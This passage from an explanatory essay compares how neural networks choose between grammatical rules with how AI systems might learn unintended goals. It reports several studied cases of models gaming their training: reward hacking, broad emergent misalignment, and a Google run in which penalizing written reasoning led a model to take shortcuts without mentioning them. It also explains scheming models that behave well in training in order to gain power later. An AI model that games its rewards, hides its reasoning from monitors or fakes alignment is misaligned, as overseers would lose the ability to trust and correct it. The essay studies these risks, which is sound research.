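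But the same data cannot separate $B$ from $N$, because both make the same predictions about birds. As with the two rules for forming questions, the choice depends on the prior. Betley, Cocola and colleagues give two reasons why the prior may favour $B$. First, the narrow persona may be more complex, since it needs an extra condition, and they cite Turner and colleagues' measurements as evidence that fine-tuning penalizes this kind of complexity. Second, the broad persona is more plausible given what the model learned in pretraining. GPT-4.1's training data includes many texts by 19th-century speakers, but probably none by people who speak that way only when someone mentions birds.

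The researchers describe this as an explanation after the fact. They have no general theory that predicts how far a model will generalize from a new dataset, and they have not measured the complexity of the bird personas. Their account also assumes that the narrow and broad lessons fit the data equally well, whereas Turner and colleagues found that the broad medical solution fit better.

Further experiments show that the broad lesson can be hard to predict from the examples. Fine-tuning on 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music, led a model to adopt his persona and become broadly misaligned, even though no single fact identified him. In a follow-up experiment, these examples had a distinctive format, and ordinary helpful examples made up the other 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that format. A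 model can therefore learn to limit a behaviour to a narrow condition when the data clearly mark that condition and include enough examples of normal behaviour outside it.

A model can also extend a condition to cases that never occurred in training. In one experiment, the training examples contained codes with a number hidden in a fixed position, and the model had to act like the US president with that number. With some random seeds but not others, it learned to do this for presidents missing from the data. The successful runs went from chance to perfect accuracy quite suddenly during the second pass through the data. As in structural grokking, the training loss showed no matching change, so it could not be used to detect when the model's rule changed.

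### Attempts to steer the choice

Developers can influence which lesson a model learns by giving the bad examples an innocent explanation. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. A model that writes insecure code on request is only following instructions, so training on these examples is less likely to change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues' control, in which the prompts request insecure code, works in much the same way.

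In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks and then became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that three remedies worked in that study: inoculation prompting, preventing the exploits, and making safety training more diverse. Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect inoculation to help with their datasets too, but point out that it requires knowing in advance which generalization to prevent. Few people would anticipate, for example, that a model might act as if it were the 19th century.

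The KL penalty similarly requires someone to choose the situations in which the model should not change. It can also have side effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results with publicly available models. The models consistently learned to exploit the scoring, but broad misalignment appeared only in some tests. Adding a KL penalty reduced the misalignment. It also kept the models' reasoning close to the original model's, so the reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem even when the solution exploited the scoring.

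Developers could also try to change the prior before fine-tuning starts. In model spec midtraining, a model first trains on documents that explain its intended values, and then on examples of good conduct. If those examples fit two lessons equally well, the earlier documents can determine which one the model learns. Suppose that a model initially favours an unintended lesson by 10 to 1. Documents that multiply the odds of the intended lesson by 50 would leave the model favouring that lesson by 5 to 1, and the ambiguous examples would not change those odds.

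This calculation assumes an ideal Bayesian learner. Betley, Cocola and colleagues propose experiments on how earlier documents influence what a model later learns from narrow data. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found suggest that pretraining text can supply a broad lesson. Pretraining also changed which grammatical rule transformers preferred. Neither result shows that a description of good values would outweigh what the model learned from the rest of its training text.

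### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a case of ambiguous training in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking improper shortcuts, such as exploiting a flawed test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. The penalty was meant to teach a model to take fewer shortcuts, but the model could also avoid the penalty by mentioning fewer shortcuts in its reasoning.

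Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

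If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Wording about shortcuts fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or described them in other terms.

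In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so it is a weak guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Anthropic has had similar accidents, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could inherit misleading reasoning if their training starts from such a model's output.

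A simplified example shows why training can favor staying silent about a shortcut. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a solution that passes the tests and loses half a point for mentioning a shortcut.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem properly | 1 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 |
| Tries to solve the problem properly and fails | 0 |

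Honest work and silent shortcuts get the same reward on problems the model can solve, but the shortcuts get more on problems that are too hard for it. The reward therefore favours the wrong lesson, and adding more hard problems would make this worse.

### Are these cases of goal misgeneralization?

A *Nature* referee asked how emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralization, since almost any harmful goal that a model extends to new situations could count as both. The authors replied that the two are related, but that it is hard to say their models have goals at all. In one test, for example, the model behaved much the same whether the prompt offered it points or threatened to take them away. The published paper describes the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. This satisfied the first referee, but another maintained that the model simply infers a hidden objective from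 the code and applies it to other questions.

Shah and colleagues' definition requires no inner goal. A model fits it here if it can still give harmless answers but consistently gives harmful ones. About 80% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's coherent answers to the main questions were not misaligned, so it can still give harmless answers but does not consistently give harmful ones. It therefore does not clearly fit the definition. GPT-4.1 comes closer because it gave misaligned answers about half the time.

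The definition also depends on what the developer intended. A security company might fine-tune a model to write insecure code to test the company's defences. The narrow lesson would then be the intended goal, and "be harmful" would be a proxy that agrees with that goal on every training example. The bird experiment has the same structure, but "behave as if it were the 19th century" is hardly a goal. Betley, Cocola and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as an instance of this wider tendency to generalize from narrow data.

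Google's case fits the definitions less well, because both exclude failures that result from a badly chosen reward. The model can avoid the penalty by staying silent, so the reward is badly chosen for any problem the model cannot solve honestly. The reward leaves the choice between honest work and silent shortcuts open only on problems the model can solve honestly.

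## How far the lessons from syntax carry over to goals

Applying the grammar results to the goals of advanced AI systems takes an argument with three premises:

- Training can leave a system's goal underspecified, just as it can leave a grammatical rule underspecified.
- The same kinds of factor decide which goal the system learns.
- Small, controlled experiments show how those factors work in much larger systems.

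### How well the premises hold

There is a strong case that training data can leave a model's goals underspecified. The rewards in CoinRun fitted two goals, and the bad medical advice fitted both a narrow lesson and a broad one.

Some philosophers would object that a network has no goal beyond its behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, small black dots are nearly always flies, so evolution could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour, so there is no hidden fact about what the frog is aiming at. Still, the difference matters in practice, because a frog that ​"aims at flies" and one that "aims at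 dots" would behave differently wherever dots aren't flies. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

Many of the factors that affect which grammatical rule a model learns also affect which goal it learns. Random seeds changed which colour channel maze agents used, and a few disambiguating levels were enough to redirect CoinRun agents. Pretraining may matter too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, and that this makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. But a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Warstadt and colleagues found a simpler version of this gap in models that could recognize a linguistic feature but sorted sentences by a surface one.

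The third premise is the weakest, because goals raise difficulties that grammar experiments avoid.

### What the grammar experiments avoid

McCoy and colleagues could write 10,000 questions that distinguished the two rules because they knew both rules and which one was right. Researchers have no complete list of the goals a model might learn. *What goals will AIs have?* describes several that the same training might produce, including a distorted version of the developers' instructions, a desire for reward itself, and proxies such as knowledge or power. A situation in which two of these goals lead to different behavior may not distinguish the others.

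*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) discusses "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, but a model whose main goal is to be deployed and a model with the intended goal should both refuse, so a refusal wouldn't distinguish between them. *From Personas to Intentions* finds that most methods for studying the characters of language models don't gather evidence that could separate competing explanations of the models' motives.

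Another difference is that an agent partly produces its own training data, as *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out. A grammar network receives the same 100,000 examples whatever rule it is learning, while an agent's actions affect which situations it meets and which rewards it gets. If an agent tries to cheat on a task early in training and receives a penalty, it may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have earned more reward. Its experience would then fit both "never cheat" and "cheat when it earns more reward", even though the training environment could have distinguished the two rules.

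The largest difference between syntax and goals arises if a model understands its training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as a means of gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a model whose long-term goal is to collect gold coins. If it knows that training will change it when it performs badly, its best strategy is to do whatever training rewards and collect coins later. Moving the coin in some training levels would not reveal this model's goal, because it would go wherever the developers wanted.

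Write $T$ for the situations that the model recognizes as training or tests, $s$ for the schemer's policy and $a$ for the policy of a model with the intended goal. If the schemer plays its part perfectly, then

$$V^R(s;\theta)=V^R(a;\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in }T.$$

In question formation, adding disambiguating sentences to the training data separates the two rules, because the linear rule gets those sentences wrong. Here, any new example that the model recognizes as training belongs to $T$, where both policies earn full reward, so adding such examples doesn't separate the policies.

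Real schemers might make mistakes. Hubinger expects that developers could catch some early schemers by staging opportunities to misbehave, but he thinks training on these cases would mostly teach a model to be more careful. Mallen and Shlegeris think training might remove schemers that can't tell staged opportunities from real ones. Carlsmith notes that a model that does not yet understand its training has no reason to hide a bad goal, so training can still penalize the goal.

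### Would training favour the simplest goal?

If performance in training can't separate two goals, inductive bias has to. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly. One has the developers' objective built in as its own goal. Another has a pointer to its knowledge of what the developers want. The third is a schemer with some other long-term goal. He treats a model's complexity as a sum:

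$$K_{\text{model}}=K_{\text{knowledge}}+K_{\text{planning}}+K_{\text{goal}}.$$

All three models need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in how much information it takes to specify their goals. Specifying a complicated objective in full takes a lot of information, and specifying a correct pointer to it takes somewhat less. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips, however complicated the developers' objective is. If training favours simple models, it should therefore favour schemers.

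Scheming models are slower, because they have to work out that pleasing the developers serves their own goal. Hubinger doubts that this slowness will prevent scheming, since he expects models selected for speed to generalize poorly. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that fit the training data did worst on new sentences.

In the discussion below the talk, Robert Kirk objects that a schemer also needs to know the full training objective to pursue it convincingly. A model with the intended goal could specify its goal by referring to the same knowledge, so that goal might be no more complex than the schemer's.

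Carlsmith estimates how small the difference could be. Suppose a model represents $2^{50}$ concepts, or about $10^{15}$. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one weight, pointing to an average concept instead of the simplest one requires at most 50 extra weights, out of perhaps a trillion.

Whether 50 weights matter depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith thinks the most plausible reason is that simpler solutions leave more weights free for other uses, in which case 50 weights are negligible. But if every extra bit halved a model's probability, 50 bits would favour the schemer by $10^{15}$ to 1. Hubinger leaves the size of the gap open, but thinks developers could probably overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

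The measure of simplicity is also uncertain, as it was for grammars, where merging symbols removed most of the hierarchical grammar's lead. If simplicity alone determined a model's goal, that goal might have nothing to do with its training. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to maximize hydrogen in the universe, if that were the simplest goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. The agents in maze and coin experiments did learn proxies closely tied to their training, such as corners and colours, but these agents were not capable of scheming.

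### Counting the possible goals

A related argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while few goals would make a model behave well in training for other reasons. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions. In the strict counting argument, every individual model that performs well is equally likely, so nearly all the probability goes to schemers. The hazy counting argument is weaker. It holds that because so many goals could lead to scheming, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training prevents it.

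Carlsmith relies on the hazy version because the strict one ignores how strongly training selects among goals. Suppose $2^{100}$ goals lead to scheming for every one that doesn't. If each training step can rule out half of the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and large training runs have far more.

Belrose and Pope reject both versions, because the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize at all. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

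$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

Almost all functions that fit the training data give wrong answers to almost all the other problems, yet the network generalized. Researchers have rewarded failure on new examples to produce networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, but ordinary training rarely produces such networks.

In the discussion below the essay, several people reply that the argument should count settings of the weights, because training chooses weights. A simple function usually corresponds to more settings than a complicated one. Imagine a network with 100 weights that can each be 0 or 1. If a function depends on only 40 of them, the other 60 can take either value, so $2^{60}$ settings produce it. If it depends on 90, only $2^{10}$ settings do. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks generalize. On this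 view, counting and simplicity are the same argument, and anyone making it still has to show that schemers are simpler.

One participant in the discussion pointed out that randomizing the coin's position in a few percent of CoinRun levels was enough to make agents seek the coin, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. Another replied that this was weak evidence about scheming, because CoinRun agents could not understand their training, while a capable schemer would get every level right whatever its goal. Their disagreement is about the third premise, that we can learn about much more capable systems from small experiments.

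*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem of defining a random goal to Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning for lines or goals until we specify how to choose them.

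A critic of that essay argues that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals. The essay's author replies that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution produced legs many times. The author still thinks counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works.

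The resulting estimates differ widely. Carlsmith gives about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with standard methods and aware of its situation, would be a schemer. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at 0.1% or less. Hubinger gives about 90% for reinforcement learning scaled up indefinitely in complex environments, though he asks readers not to take his numbers too seriously. These estimates are for different conditions, and none is based on measurements of how training selects between such goals.

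### When a less accurate solution wins

So far, the competing goals have earned the same reward. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a system could learn the wrong goal even when the training data favour the right one. Their argument comes from singular learning theory and uses the measure of complexity $\lambda$ that Wang and Murfet applied to bracket networks. Let $S$ be a simple solution with a slightly higher average loss $\ell$, and $A$ a more accurate but more complex one. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner's odds are roughly

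$$\log\frac{p(S)}{p(A)}\approx(\lambda_A-\lambda_S)\log n-n(\ell_S-\ell_A).$$

The simple solution's advantage grows with the logarithm of $n$, while its disadvantage grows with $n$ itself. If the solutions differ by 10 in complexity and 0.01 in loss, the simple one is ahead until about 9,100 examples, when the more accurate one overtakes it. If their losses are equal, the more complex solution never catches up.

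Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that alignment may often have this form. Even if thousands of pages of instructions specify a single best way to behave, a model might find a simpler strategy that satisfies them in most cases. More data can solve this problem because the data favour the right solution, but it may not help against a schemer that performs perfectly in training.

The formula describes Bayesian inference, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the most probable solution. Transformers trained on linear regression give the formula some support, since they first approached a simple, general solution and later switched to memorizing. The late shift in question formation might be another example, but only if the hierarchical rule is the more complex and more accurate solution for a transformer. The comparison of hand-written grammars suggested that it isn't. The argument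 also assumes that the intended goal is more complex than the shortcut, which has to be shown for each case.

### Motives that survive training

Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict an AI's motives by asking which ones would cause their own survival. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it detects some. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions, and the strongest ones guide the AI after deployment. Three kinds of motive could do as well as possible under this process.

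| Motive | What it aims at | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | reward, or influence over the deployed AI's behaviour | keeps doing whatever training would reward |
| Scheming | a long-term result that requires being deployed | tries to gain power |
| A kludge | a mixture of narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users | depends on the mixture |

Fitness-seeking, scheming and kludges can all lead to the same behaviour in training, so other influences must determine which one a model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, that counting arguments favour scheming over fitness-seeking, and that speed may favour kludges. Pretraining on human text could favour the motives that developers intended. As in the grammar experiments, the outcome depends on both fit to the training signal and inductive bias.

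In question formation, the hierarchical rule is always correct, but the motive that developers intend an AI to have may not fit the training signal best. If a faulty test rewards cheating, an AI that follows its instructions honestly gets less reward than one that cheats. Incomplete training can reduce this disadvantage. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

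Developers also select models when they test them and decide whether to release them. An honest test could eliminate models that seek reward but miss schemers, which have a reason to pass. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the original account leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives. It also predicts that AIs will change one another's motives after deployment, much as culture changes people's motives. A network that turns statements into questions neither reflects nor influences other networks.

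### Does the order of learning matter?

Mallen and Shlegeris say their model would be of little help if training were strongly path-dependent, meaning that its result depended heavily on the steps along the way. Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. Carlsmith finds this too broad and separates three questions: whether a different random seed would change the result, whether a slightly different training procedure would, and whether it matters that training has to build a model step by step instead of producing the finished one directly.

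Differences between seeds in grammar experiments show that the seed can affect which rule a network learns, but not that the order of learning does. Hubinger cited the 100 BERT models that handled unusual sentences differently as evidence of high path dependence. He cited grokking as evidence of low path dependence, because networks in those experiments eventually arrive at the same exact solution. But Chris Mingard and colleagues found that in some settings, training gives roughly the same results as drawing random weights repeatedly until a network fits the data. Two such draws can produce networks with different rules, even though the procedure has no path. Carlsmith therefore argues that the differences among the BERT models don't show that the order of learning matters.

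Experiments that change the order of the data are more direct. Suppose that a network takes one small training step on text $A$ and one on text $B$. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest, and let the matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how the gradients change as the weights change. With step size $\eta$, the step on $A$ changes the gradient for $B$ by about $-\eta H_Bg_A$. The two orders therefore lead to weights that differ by about

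$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B).$$

*Commutator Memory* (2026) used the expression in brackets to identify which text each of two trained models had learned from first. The method was right in 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace of training order faded with further training.

The order of training data can also affect the grammar a model learns. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), giving models text with more varied verbs early in training raised their accuracy on one test of sentences with *wh*-words by about 9 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in models with 14 to 70 million weights and absent at 410 million, so such effects may not carry over to large models. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) found that the order of training data changed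 which word orders were easiest for networks to learn, but not in a consistent direction.

When developers should intervene depends partly on whether early learning has lasting effects. If it does, they can test a half-trained model and try to give it good goals before it understands its training. Small differences between companies' training procedures could then lead to different goals. If early learning matters little, later training may erase these early changes, and developers would have to change what training favours in the end, for example through the data, the objective or the architecture.

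Early tests can mislead even when the path of training affects which rule a model learns. The question-formation networks shifted to the hierarchical rule late in training, so an early test would have missed the change, although some of Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuned models did keep their early strategy.

Hubinger expects scheming whether or not the path training takes matters. If it does, he thinks a model will learn rough proxies first and then come to understand its training. It would then be easier to extend the proxies into long-term goals than to correct them. Kirk doubts that extending them is easy, since long-term goals can't improve a model's performance until it can plan far ahead. Carlsmith thinks scheming is more likely if the path matters. He guesses that a direct comparison of finished models would favour non-schemers, because they avoid the extra reasoning that scheming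 requires, but that a model might acquire a schemer's goal early in training and keep it.

### From low-level biases to scheming

Some researchers doubt that work on inductive bias can tell us much about scheming, because "inductive bias" usually refers to low-level preferences, such as a preference for smooth functions over jagged ones, while scheming involves plans and long-term goals. Belrose and Pope see a direct connection. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is testing it. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need.

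Belrose and Pope give these arguments only briefly, and later results weaken them. GPT-4.1's Hitler persona, which depended on format, shows that a small cue can trigger a large change in behaviour, at least when the training data clearly mark the cue. Models that write out their reasoning can also take many more steps than their network's depth allows in a single pass.

Other researchers would rather study the traits themselves. They ask when a model learns a general policy instead of a narrow one, how earlier training makes some policies easier to learn, and how hard it is to remove a policy afterwards. Findings about simple networks can suggest explanations, which experiments on the traits would then have to test. Turner and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they compared narrow and broad misalignment, but neither tendency required the model to understand its own training.
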